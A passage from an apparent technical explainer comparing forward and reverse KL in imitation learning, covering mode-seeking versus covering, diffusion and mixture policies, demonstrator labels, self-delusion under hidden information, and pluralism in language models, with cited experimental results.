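The result depends on ε. Ke and colleagues found that reverse KL strongly favoured A except at high values of ε, forward KL strongly favoured M, and Jensen–Shannon fell in between. At ε = 0.5, M never picks c and matches the demonstrator exactly, so it is the best choice under any divergence. At ε = 0.05, M picks c 90% of the time, yet forward KL still favours it because M's divergence is finite (2.3) and A's is infinite. This is the experiment's strongest argument against forward KL. The evidence against Jensen–Shannon is weaker. By symmetry, it switches from A to M at ε = 0.25, where half of M's choices are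 ones the demonstrator never makes and A omits half of the demonstrator's behaviour. The setting of 0.28 is only just past that point.

The other small experiment uses a 3×3 grid with an undesirable centre, where the demonstrations take more than one route from start to finish. Ke and colleagues added noise to the choice of action (0.14) and to the resulting move (0.15), and again enumerated every policy. The best policy under reverse KL turned right and followed one of the demonstrated routes. The best under forward KL and Jensen–Shannon went up, between the demonstrated routes.

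For an imitator with very few options, these calculations agree with the formulas. At the 0.28 setting, none of the three bandit policies can mix a and b without sometimes choosing c.

Ke and colleagues then trained policies step by step on estimated divergences, and again only reverse KL led to a single mode. This comparison is biased against forward KL. Their estimates of forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were often well below the true values, perhaps because a sample of the imitator's behaviour can't include actions the imitator never takes. Behavioural cloning minimises forward KL without estimating it.

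Ke and colleagues' largest experiment used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to train simulated robots to run, hop or reach. The demonstrator was a program trained by reinforcement learning, and its behaviour had a single mode. Both the reverse KL method and GAIL kept getting stuck, so the researchers mixed in some of the task's true reward, with a weight of 0.2. Reverse KL then scored higher than GAIL on three tasks and about the same on the other three. These results provide little evidence about committing to one demonstrator, because the demonstrations contained no disagreement and the imitators had help from the true reward.

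### Does mode-seeking explain better imitation?

If committing to one demonstrator is an advantage, it might explain why adversarial methods such as AIRL do much better than behavioural cloning when demonstrations are scarce, since AIRL and cloning use opposite directions of KL. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* tested this against another explanation, which is that AIRL also trains the imitator to visit the same situations as the demonstrator, whereas cloning only matches the actions taken in them.

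To separate the two, the researchers built a forward KL version of AIRL, called FAIRL, by changing only the reward. If h is AIRL's reward, FAIRL's is −h exp(h). They trained each method on demonstrations from a single trained program. With four demonstrations, the average scores over three training runs were:

| Task | Cloning | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
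| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

Both adversarial methods far outperformed cloning and remained ahead with 16 and 32 demonstrations. The direction of KL therefore can't be the main reason for the gap. The paper attributes the gap to matching the situations the demonstrator encounters.

Behavioural cloning also minimises forward KL over whole routes, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit it would reproduce the demonstrator's situations too. But with only four demonstrations, it has no examples to learn from once a small error takes it somewhere new, while AIRL and FAIRL both train by acting in the simulator.

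The paper leaves open whether mode-seeking helps when demonstrators disagree, because testing that would require demonstrations with several modes. Much of the other evidence has the same gap. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced AIRL, found a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL on standard tasks, using 50 demonstrations from one trained program. *f-GAIL* learned a divergence for each of six tasks, and the learned divergences differed from both reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon. Its imitators outperformed AIRL, GAIL and the method of Ke and colleagues on all six tasks, but its demonstrators were also trained programs.

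Differences in implementation can also be larger than differences between divergences. In *f-GAIL*'s tests, AIRL reached about 20% of the expert's score on Walker from four demonstrations. In the table above, AIRL's score on Walker is about 80% of what DAgger achieved with 32 demonstrations from the same expert.

The evidence for reverse KL is weaker when the demonstrators are human. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with varied settings. AIRL's reward did best on demonstrations from trained programs, but GAIL's did best on human ones. They suspect this is because Jensen–Shannon has a maximum value. The human demonstrators stopped when they thought they had finished, while the imitator always had to run for 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Reverse KL can penalise such unavoidable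 mismatches without limit. However, only two tasks had human demonstrations, opening a door and hammering a nail. FAIRL did much worse than the other methods, and they suspect the cause is the exponential in its reward, which can produce enormous values.

They also point out that one person's demonstrations can have several modes. Someone who pauses to think stays idle for many time steps in the same situation, then acts in a single step. An imitator that committed to the more common choice in that situation would never move.

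### Which demonstrator the imitator copies

The case for committing holds only if it doesn't matter which demonstrator the imitator copies. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on where training starts and on each mode's share of the data. The −ln w rule implies that reverse KL favours the majority, even when the majority is careless.

Other training methods can favour the majority too. *IMLE Policy* (2025) describes a task in which people demonstrate pushing a T-shaped block. Near the middle, they push left as often as right, but near an edge they mostly push towards the closer side. A diffusion model tended to favour one direction near the edges. Flow matching, a related method, averaged the directions, while the paper's own method kept both.

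*Imitating the Imperfect* selects by skill instead. It assumes that there is one best policy and that demonstrator i follows it with some unknown probability αᵢ. The method trains a classifier to predict who produced each action. Good actions come more often from skilled people, so a formula can convert these predictions into the probability that each action is good. The method uses these probabilities to re-estimate every αᵢ, then retrains the classifier and repeats the process. The demonstrations alone don't show which of the two kinds of action is good, so an expert must label at least one example.

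In one test, every αᵢ was between 0.05 and 0.15, so at least 85% of the data was poor. The method still performed about as well as methods trained only on the good data. An imitator that minimised reverse KL to the pooled data would have chosen the poor behaviour if it had to choose between the two. So an imitator can commit to the better behaviour, but this requires a record of who demonstrated what and a single standard of quality for everyone.

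An imitator can also commit to behaviour that nobody demonstrated. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats each demonstrated action as an imperfect version of what the person meant to do. It considers a set of nearby actions and adds an entropy penalty that makes the robot settle confidently on one of them. When a simulated person gave noisy demonstrations of a V-shaped curve, the method recovered the simple shape, whereas ordinary cloning fitted the noise. But as the set gets larger, the robot's behaviour can move away from anything the person showed. Low entropy alone therefore doesn't provide the safety Ke and colleagues want, which requires that somebody demonstrated the chosen behaviour.

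### When the disagreement is about values

Ke and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where one mode is enough or where the dominant one is desirable. Imitating writers who disagree about car-free streets doesn't meet that condition, because the people whose answer the imitator drops would object. The distinction also matters for language models. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* predicts that supervised fine-tuning and adversarial imitation will produce different behaviour because they minimise opposite directions of KL.

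If 70% of the writers recommend the streets and 30% leave the decision to the reader, an imitator that always recommends the streets has a reverse KL of 0.36, the same as the imitator that copied the 70% majority of drivers. The loss doesn't reflect what the minority wrote, their reasons, or whether any of them objected.

People who check the language model's answers wouldn't notice that a view is missing, because every answer is of a kind that some writer gave. Someone has to compare the answers with the original data to find the omission. Committing is safe for the car because it, too, only does the kind of thing that some demonstrator did.

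Ke and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the obstacle without dropping any demonstrators. If the designers already know that demonstrators avoid obstacles, they can keep maximum likelihood and add a direct penalty for hitting one. This works when people can specify the unsafe behaviour in advance, as they can with a collision. Such a penalty is much harder to write for an answer that combines two views badly.

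An imitator that commits on each question separately can still blend its demonstrators across questions. Suppose three writers each support two of three proposals, and each opposes a different one. An imitator that sides with the majority on each proposal supports all three, which none of the writers did.

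## The case for covering every demonstrator

Those who favour covering every demonstrator accept that blending is dangerous, but they argue that minimising forward KL leads to it only when the imitator can't represent the demonstrators' alternatives separately. They hold that an imitator that can do this, and can also see what it has done so far in a run, will mix, so nobody has to decide which demonstrators to drop.

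### Where the crash comes from

If demonstrators swerve left around a tree half the time and right the other half, an imitator that does the same has a forward KL of zero. An imitator that always drives into the tree gives zero probability to every demonstration, so its forward KL is infinite. This contradicts the common criticism, made in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021), that the mode-covering effect of KL sends the learner straight into the tree.

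Squared error reverses the ranking and favours driving straight over swerving. Suppose the swerves end three metres to either side of the tree. Driving straight has a mean squared error of 9. Always going left has an error of 0 on half the demonstrations and 36 on the rest, which averages 18, as does swerving at random. A model that can output only one number therefore minimises squared error by predicting the mean, even though that steers it into the tree.

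Swamy's experiment fits this explanation. A simulated drone learned to fly through a forest from an expert who avoided trees in many different ways. The version trained with DAgger flew into the first tree it saw because it was matching the mean of the expert's actions. The crash is good evidence against averaging actions, but the experiment doesn't test forward KL with an output distribution that can represent swerving to either side.

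### Outputs with more than one peak

One remedy is to divide the range of steering angles into bins and train the imitator to predict a probability for each bin, as a language model does for each token. It can then put about half its probability on the left, about half on the right and almost none in between. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) describes two drawbacks. Binning rounds off the actions. Imitators also usually choose each part of an action, such as side and speed, separately, which produces combinations that no demonstrator showed, as with the mixed spellings earlier. Predicting each part conditional on the ones before it avoids the second problem but makes the model harder to work with.

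Another remedy is a mixture output, where the network produces several bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. With two curves, this is the model class that recovered the 70/30 split of drivers exactly. The designer has to choose the number of curves in advance, which is difficult without knowing how many ways of doing the task appear in the data.

A *diffusion policy* needs neither bins nor a fixed number of peaks. In training, a network sees a demonstrated action with a random amount of noise added and learns to predict the noise. To act, the imitator starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step until it has an action. The network still learns by squared error, so it predicts an average, but of the noise in a partly cleaned action. If that action lies well to the left, only demonstrations of going left could plausibly have produced it, so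 removing the predicted noise moves it closer to them. The random starting noise largely determines which side the action ends up on.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Diffusion Policy* that training a diffusion policy also minimises a bound on the KL divergence between the data and the model. The bound comes from maximum likelihood, so this is forward KL. If forward KL itself caused blending, diffusion policies should crash into obstacles more often than most policies.

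In *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) tested a close version of the obstacle example on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to get past six obstacles to reach a finish line. It could take 24 routes, and people demonstrated each one four times. The researchers measured the variety of routes with an entropy that is 0 if the imitator always takes the same route and 1 if it uses all 24 equally. The three imitators below used similar transformer networks and saw the same amount of history.

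| Imitator | Successful runs | Route entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one action per situation | 83% | 0 |
| Clusters of actions, with a learned correction | 75% | 0.84 |
| Diffusion | 93% | 0.90 |

The diffusion imitator crashed least, and its entropy was equivalent to using about 17 routes equally often. The deterministic imitator usually didn't blend either. The average and spread of its success rate over six training runs match five runs that always succeeded and one that always failed, which suggests that it usually committed to one route. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) likewise observes that a network trained on squared error may settle on one mode instead of the mean. Training on squared error can therefore lead an imitator to blend or to commit, and the designer has little control over which.

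A flexible output doesn't guarantee that the imitator covers every demonstrator. In Jia and colleagues' block-stacking task for the arm, the diffusion imitator stacked at least one block in 90% of runs, but its entropy was only 0.22.

An imitator that keeps every mode may still not keep each at its true rate. Pearce and colleagues give some evidence on this from a simulated kitchen, where people chose which task to do first. People began with the microwave in 58.3% of demonstrations, the kettle in 31.6% and the bottom burner in 10.1%. A diffusion imitator began with them in 62.3%, 29.7% and 7.3% of its runs, respectively. It made the rarest choice over a quarter less often than people did, though with only 300 runs, part of that gap could be chance.

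### One demonstrator per run

An output distribution with two peaks is enough for a single decision, but a run contains many decisions, and an imitator that samples a side again at each one will weave between the two. Maximum likelihood also solves this problem if the imitator's input includes what has happened so far in the run.

Write h for the history of a run up to now, and πᵢ(h) for the probability that demonstrator i would have taken the actions in it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a run with this history came from demonstrator i is

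P(i | h) = wᵢ πᵢ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼ πⱼ(h)

The imitator with the lowest forward KL gives the next action a the same probability as the pooled data do after the same history. That is the probability of h followed by a, divided by the probability of h:

q(a | h) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(h) πᵢ(a | h) / Σⱼ wⱼ πⱼ(h) = Σᵢ P(i | h) πᵢ(a | h)

The world's responses cancel out of these fractions as long as they don't depend on who is acting. The result is an average of the demonstrators, weighted by how well each one fits the run so far. The network only has to predict the next action well. It doesn't need a list of demonstrators or a dataset that names them.

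Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data. At every step, one goes left with probability 0.9 and the other goes right with probability 0.9.

| Steps so far | Probability of the left-leaning demonstrator | Chance of left next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One left | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Two lefts | 0.99 | 0.89 |

After two lefts, the imitator behaves almost exactly like the left-leaning demonstrator. Multiplying its probabilities over ten steps gives a 0.174 chance of ten lefts in a row. The demonstrations contain such runs at the same rate, because half of them come from someone who produces ten lefts with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. The commitment is reversible. If the imitator goes left and then right, the probabilities return to 50/50.

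An imitator without memory goes left with probability 0.5 at every step. This matches the pooled data perfectly at each step, but it amounts to choosing a new demonstrator every time, so the probability of ten lefts in a row is only 0.001. A quarter of its runs have five lefts and five rights, compared with about one in 670 of the demonstrators' runs. By mixing at each step, it blends the demonstrators over the run. Its forward KL over whole runs is about 3.0 nats, compared with zero for the imitator that sees the history, so maximum likelihood favours the one that sees the history whenever both are in the model class.

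Sometimes the current situation contains enough of the history to suggest which demonstrator is being followed. The 2020 paper *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* gives the formula for a cloned policy without memory, which is the same average with P(i | s) in place of P(i | h), where s is the current situation. A car that is already two metres left of centre probably belongs to a run by someone going left, so the policy will continue left. At the moment of choice, or wherever different demonstrators' routes cross, it is harder to infer the demonstrator from s alone.

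Robots can also avoid weaving by planning several actions at once. Chi and colleagues' policy predicts a sequence of actions, and in most of their tasks it worked best when the robot carried out eight steps before predicting again. In a task where the robot could go round either side of a T-shaped block to push it, the policy went left and right about equally often and kept to one side within each run. An earlier method that sampled each action separately failed to keep to one side.

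Language models use the history by default, since each new token depends on the answer so far. If an answer about car-free streets opens with a recommendation, writers who recommend become more probable and those who leave the decision to the reader become less so. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of memorisation in language models, writes a model's output as the same kind of weighted sum, with one term for each author's style. In a 2026 post, the AI company Anthropic similarly describes pretraining as producing a predictive model that can simulate many of the characters in its training data.

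*Deep de Finetti* (2023) reaches a related result without assuming a list of authors. It uses a theorem that when the order of items in a sequence doesn't matter, predicting the next item is equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden source. Word order matters in language, so the paper claims only that the equivalence holds approximately, for features such as topic.

### Leakage and sparse data

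These results describe the best possible imitator, and a real one falls short of it. If an imitator puts a fraction ε of its probability on behaviour nobody demonstrated and is otherwise perfect, its forward KL is only −log(1 − ε), or about 0.01 nats when ε is 1%. Leaving out a demonstrator can make forward KL infinite, so an imitator that can't fit everything will usually put some probability on undemonstrated behaviour before it leaves anyone out.

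How much probability the imitator leaks onto invalid actions depends on how well it fits the demonstrations, but small leaks add up over a run. If an imitator has a 1% chance of taking an invalid action at each step, it will take at least one in about 63% of hundred-step runs. In an arcade claw game that Pearce and colleagues built, a diffusion imitator sometimes reached for a point outside every toy. Machado and Antonelo found that plain diffusion could turn both left and right at a junction but drove inconsistently through a simulated town with several junctions and no set route. They improved it by adding a squared-error loss during training only, to help the network learn which parts of the image mattered. Leakage may also explain the poor success rates that Datres and colleagues found in models covering sixteen routes.

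Ke and colleagues' position is strongest for tasks like surgery. A surgical robot that puts 1% of its probability on actions no demonstrator took is worse than one that knows only one way to grasp tissue. But for an assistant that writes essays, keeping every view may be worth an occasional muddled answer.

Limited data causes a different failure, in which the imitator covers too little. Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* that robot datasets usually contain only one action for each exact situation, because no two runs pass through quite the same one. Such data are consistent both with a demonstrator who chooses at random and with one who always makes the same choice in a given situation but a different one in situations that differ only slightly.

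To separate these, they used a synthetic demonstrator that chose equally often among four kinds of action, and trained diffusion policies on 1,000 examples. With 1,000 situations and one action for each, the policy memorised each action and repeated it, so its entropy in each situation was 0. With ten situations and a hundred actions for each, the entropy was 1, the maximum. The proportion of invalid actions was similar in both cases. With 100,000 examples, one action per situation was enough, because the policy generalised from neighbouring situations.

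So the sparse dataset produced an imitator that commits, even though it was trained with a forward KL loss and its output could have represented all four alternatives. Each alternative still appears somewhere across the dataset, but the imitator always chooses the same one when it returns to the same situation. Jia and colleagues' obstacle task avoided this problem, perhaps because all 96 demonstrations started from the same position and so showed the disagreement directly. Chia and colleagues recommend resetting the scene and asking the demonstrator for several actions from the same point, which is easy with a program in a simulator but tedious with people.

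### When demonstrators know more than the imitator

The formula for q(a | h) assumed that the world responds the same way whoever is acting. That fails when a demonstrator's choices depend on something that the imitator can't see but that affects what happens next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An imitator trained on records of this opens each box half the time. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in the data contained one, although the true chance is one half.

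Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The imitator treats its own action as evidence about the world, as if the expert had chosen it, even though the imitator chose it without the expert's information.

Experience doesn't always correct the error. In a longer example, one of five levers pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries lever 3 and gets nothing. That result is three times as likely if lever 3 is a bad lever. But the expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best, and the imitator counts its own pull as if it were the expert's. The combined effect doubles the odds that lever 3 is the best, so the imitator's probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3 even though the lever just failed. If the imitator counted only the outcome, as it should, the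 probability would fall to 1/13. In one simulated run, the imitator pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though it paid out only five times and another lever was better.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied the same kind of task over 2,000 steps. In some settings the imitator matched the expert, but in others it kept repeating its first random choice and succeeded one time in five, no better than chance. A small change in the settings could switch the outcome. On simulated robot tasks with hidden information, behavioural cloning did worse with the history than without it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) reports a related problem, in which imitators given the history learn to repeat the last action because demonstrators usually do.

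The standard correction is to treat the imitator's past actions as *interventions*, updating beliefs only on how the world responded to them. This would be a mistake when demonstrators differ only in style. A driver's preference for left or right has no effect on how the road responds, so the probabilities of the two drivers would stay at 50/50. The imitator would choose between them again at every step, and the chance of ten lefts in a row would fall back from 0.174 to 0.001. The imitator stays consistent by treating its own actions as evidence, and this can't mislead it about which driver it is copying because there is no correct answer.

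When demonstrators disagree because some know more than others, there is a fact at issue. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A car that imitates them without access to the forecast may start fast and then treat its own speed as evidence that the road is clear. Similarly, some of the people writing medical answers for a model to imitate might have seen a patient's test results. If the model opens with a confident diagnosis, it will continue as if it had seen them too.

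Many datasets probably contain both kinds of difference, and the size of the problem depends on what else the imitator can observe. Vuorio and colleagues expect little delusion when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from how the world responds to actions, and a lot when most of it comes from the demonstrators' choices. Ortega and colleagues solve the problem by letting the imitator act during training and asking an expert who knows the hidden fact what they would have done. Vuorio and colleagues instead let the imitator explore, and use the results to train a second model that infers the hidden fact. Both methods need more than recorded demonstrations. Changing the direction of KL doesn't solve the problem, because the self-deluded imitator already predicts the data as well as possible.

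### Keeping a minority's share

When demonstrators disagree about values, there is a further argument for maximum likelihood. It comes from the theory of forecasting, where a *scoring rule* grades a forecast against what actually happened. A rule is *proper* if forecasters can't expect to do better than by reporting the true probabilities. The log-probability that maximum likelihood averages is a proper score. Suppose a view has a share w in the data and the imitator expresses it with probability r. The expected score is

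w log r + (1 − w) log(1 − r)

and its slope, w/r − (1 − w)/(1 − r), is zero only when r = w. The same holds at every step of a sequence. As Ortega and colleagues note, predicting each item from those before it is optimal in expectation under this score.

Among the writers on car-free streets, 70% recommend them and 30% leave the decision to the reader. An imitator that reproduces this split has an expected log score of −0.61. If it gives the minority only 10%, its score falls to −0.76, below the −0.69 it would get by ignoring the data and giving each side 50%.

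Other ways of grading an imitator don't protect the minority. If it is graded by how often its answer agrees with a randomly chosen writer's, always recommending scores 70%, while recommending 70% of the time scores only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). An organisation that trains on log-probability and then selects models by their rate of agreement rewards matching the writers' proportions during training, but always following the majority during selection.

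Small groups get only weak protection. An imitator that expresses a 1% view only 0.1% of the time loses 0.014 on its average score, which is easy to miss among larger errors. Each view's share is also its share of the data, so a writer who produces twice as many answers counts twice as much. Mixing represents the minority only across many conversations, so a reader who asks once sees only one side. The synthesis that Sorensen and colleagues describe can represent the minority within one conversation.

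The score protects careless habits as well as principled objections, and keeping one without the other takes information that the pooled data don't contain.

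## The case for recording who demonstrated what

A third view is that pooling the demonstrations was the mistake, because it discarded who produced each one. If the dataset records this, the imitator can learn each demonstrator's distribution πᵢ separately, and its operator can decide later whom to copy and how often.

### Giving the imitator a label

The simplest way to do this is to feed the demonstrator's identity into the network along with the situation. One network can serve everybody, with a short list of numbers for each person that training adjusts. Training then minimises

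Σᵢ wᵢ KL(πᵢ‖qᵢ)

where qᵢ is the imitator's behaviour when the label is i. This is still maximum likelihood, but each term compares the imitator with one demonstrator instead of the whole crowd.

The drivers pass three metres to the left in 70% of the data and three metres to the right in the rest. An imitator limited to one bell curve must blend the two sides or commit to one. If it also receives a label for the driver's group, it can fit one curve to each group, and both forward and reverse KL fall to zero. The label also makes it possible to detect the error that Wu and Bodhwani describe, in which a model swaps two groups' rates but still matches the overall split.

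A label helps only to the extent that people differ. If every driver decides by tossing a coin, each πᵢ still has two modes, and a single bell curve still can't represent both. In Wu and Bodhwani's case, where the groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, knowing the group lowers the entropy of the choice from 0.69 nats to 0.50, and no group label can lower it further. Labels also divide the data, so someone who gave three demonstrations supplies only three examples of πᵢ, although a shared network can fill some gaps from people who behave similarly.

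### When nobody kept the labels

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) replaces the missing label with a *latent code*, a variable whose meaning the imitator learns during training. The designer fixes the number of codes and how often each occurs. The imitator draws a code c at the start of a run and keeps it until the end.

Ordinary GAIL gives the imitator no reason to use the code, so it could simply ignore it. InfoGAIL therefore adds a second network, Q, which tries to guess the code from the imitator's behaviour, and rewards the imitator when Q guesses well. The reward is

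L = E( log Q(c | run) ) + H(c) ≤ I(c; run)

H(c) is the entropy of the code, and I is the *mutual information*, a measure of how much the run reveals about the code. With two equally likely codes, L is 0 if Q always gives both codes equal probability, and log 2, or about 0.69, if Q always identifies the code from the behaviour with certainty. Training minimises GAIL's usual loss minus a multiple of L. In practice Q takes one situation and action at a time as input, because processing whole runs would require too much computation.

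In a driving simulator, people overtook another car on the left or the right, giving 80 demonstrations of 100 frames each. GAIL passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was clear of the other car. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which compares single situation–action pairs instead of whole runs. InfoGAIL learned two separate manoeuvres. Its Q network correctly sorted 81.9% of the human pairs by side without seeing labels, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 90.8% for an image-recognition network. The imitator also had help from a constant reward for every step it survived.

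The codes can bring blending back. In a cornering task with one code for the inside lane and one for the outside, the researchers set the code halfway between the two and got a turn that neither code produced. They present this as generalisation, which it probably is on a bend. But in the overtaking task, a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right would hit the other car.

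The fixed code frequencies cause another problem. Suppose the designer gives two codes equal frequency, but 70% of the drivers go left and 30% go right. To match the data, the imitator must always go left under one code and go left in 40% of runs under the other, so the second code corresponds to neither group.

### Components that commit in a mixture that covers

*Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) uses the two directions of KL for different purposes. Its imitator is a mixture of small policies, called components, each of which selects the demonstrations it learns from.

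With only one component, the method gives each recorded example n a weight cₙ, with the weights adding up to one, and maximises

Σₙ cₙ log q(aₙ | sₙ) + η H(c)

Here aₙ is the demonstrated action, sₙ is the situation, H(c) is the entropy of the weights and η is a setting. Training alternates between updating the weights and refitting the component by weighted maximum likelihood, holding the other fixed each time. The best weights for a given component are proportional to q(aₙ | sₙ)^(1/η), so examples that the component already predicts well count for more.

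When η is 1, the objective equals −Σₙ cₙ log( cₙ / q(aₙ | sₙ) ), which has the form of a negative KL(c‖q). Refitting q reduces a forward KL, because the average is over demonstrations. Changing c reduces a reverse KL, because the average is over c, the distribution that training now adjusts. The component commits because it can drop examples it fits badly. Unlike the reverse KL methods described earlier, this one needs only the recorded examples.

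The setting η controls how much a component reduces the weight of demonstrations far from its prediction. Suppose a component predicts a position of −3 with a standard deviation of one metre. At η = 1, a demonstration at +3 gets about 66 million times less weight than one at −3. At η = 18, it gets 37% as much. As η grows further, all the weights become equal and the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

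With many components, the entropy term applies to their combined weights, so it rewards the mixture for covering the whole dataset. Before normalisation, component z's weight on example n becomes

q_z(aₙ | sₙ)^(1/η) × r_z(n)

where r_z(n) is the share of that example's total weight that z held after the previous round. A component therefore loses interest in examples that another has taken. Expectation–maximisation (EM), the standard way to fit a mixture, also divides examples among components, but each example's shares must add up to one, so some component always has to accommodate it. Here the total weight on an awkward example can shrink towards zero.

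Blessing and colleagues tested 50 components on the 24-route obstacle course described earlier. They also used a task in which the arm pushes two blocks into two target zones, which it can do in four possible sequences. Entropy again runs from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Obstacle success | Route entropy | Block success | Sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
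| Information Maximizing Curriculum | 86% | 0.93 | 52% | 0.65 |
| Mixture trained by EM | 68% | 0.90 | 46% | 0.71 |
| Diffusion | 72% | 0.64 | 52% | 0.71 |

The new method clearly did best on the obstacle course. On block pushing, it succeeded about as often as diffusion, but its sequences were less varied than those of either alternative. Its advantage over EM was clearest with one or five components, when EM averaged the routes and the new method followed the few it could represent.

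The obstacle result is less impressive beside that of Jia and colleagues' diffusion imitator, which reached 93% success with an entropy of 0.90 without any component choosing its data. That imitator received the history of the run. Blessing and colleagues' imitator has no memory and picks a component afresh from each observation, and they suggest adding history as an improvement. Its components also don't correspond to people, so it may preserve a minority's route without anyone being able to tell whose it was.

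### When demonstrators differ in skill

Names can also help an imitator to commit. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use them to work out who is good at the task. Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one best policy π* and that each demonstrator follows a noisy version of it:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

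|A| is the number of possible actions, and ρᵢ(s) is demonstrator i's expertise in situation s, between 0 and 1. At 1 the person follows the best policy, and at 0 they act at random. With four actions and an expertise of 0.2, someone picks the best action 40% of the time. The network estimates π* and everyone's expertise together by maximum likelihood, then keeps only π*.

In a simulated grid with obstacles, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost entirely at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1 and behavioural cloning scored 0.18. But cloning scored only 0.63 when all ten were competent, so bad demonstrators account for only part of the gap. In another task, six people guided a robot arm to put a nut on a rod. ILEED and the best cloning baseline both succeeded 78% of the time when trained on the full dataset, and ILEED did better on every subset, by three to eight percentage points.

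ILEED's expertise estimates look sensible. Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED their endgames without the ratings. Its estimates rose in the same order as the ratings, from 0.921 to 0.933. ILEED can also combine the strengths of different demonstrators. In a sequence of three grid tasks, each of three demonstrators was expert at one task and almost random at the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator.

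ILEED's assumption is reasonable when the task has a best answer and people's mistakes are unsystematic, as in a chess endgame. It fails when people choose between equally good alternatives. Suppose one driver always goes left, another always goes right, and the possible actions are left, right and straight on. If ILEED treats both as experts, the best policy it can fit is 50/50, with an average log-probability of −0.69. If it treats the first as an expert and the second as someone acting at random, the average is ½ log 1 + ½ log ⅓ = −0.55. On this choice alone, maximum likelihood therefore favours treating a competent driver as random. With more than four possible actions, it would favour treating both as experts, because a random policy would give the second driver's choices too low a probability. The same arithmetic applies to writers who disagree about values, where "low expertise" would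 mean holding the less common view.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a language model can be *pluralistic*, meaning able to represent a range of values and perspectives.

- An *Overton pluralistic* model gives every reasonable answer to a question, either as a set or in one response that synthesises them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public considers acceptable.
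- A *steerably pluralistic* model takes an attribute along with the question, such as a culture or a school of thought, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects it.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Distributional pluralism is mixing, provided the mixture matches the population whose views matter. The people who wrote the training data may not be a fair sample of that population. Steerable pluralism is conditioning on a label and then committing to that perspective for the request. Overton pluralism is neither mixing nor conditioning, although a response that synthesises the answers can be a useful blend. A model that commits to one answer and can't be steered away from it has none of these three kinds of pluralism.

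These aims can conflict, because a distributionally pluralistic model gives each reader only one of the answers that an Overton pluralistic model would present together. Overton pluralism can also give a fringe view undue weight, and distributional pluralism repeats a harmful opinion as often as the population holds it.

Recent papers still use these categories. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation to an individual user as steerable pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to present several perspectives without relying on other models.

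### Do fine-tuned models keep the spread of human answers?

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, trained models to be steerable and to match distributions. They gathered more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, many of them records of how one person answered a series of questions. Each training sequence contains many examples from the same source. A description of the task comes first, though they sometimes leave it out. The model learns by ordinary maximum likelihood to predict each output from the ones before it. It can infer the demonstrator from those earlier outputs, so the sequence doesn't have to include the person's name.

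Spectrum Tuning trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets, mostly of human answers, from sources not used in training. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distributions was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned versions that their developers release as assistants. In 21 comparisons with the pretrained models, Spectrum Tuning did better in ten, equally well in ten and worse in one. So the gain over pretraining is modest, and most of the benefit comes from avoiding the effects of instruction tuning. The choice of data also mattered, with a divergence of 0.086 after training on the varied data and 0.111 after training on the same number of sequences from tasks that test knowledge and ability.

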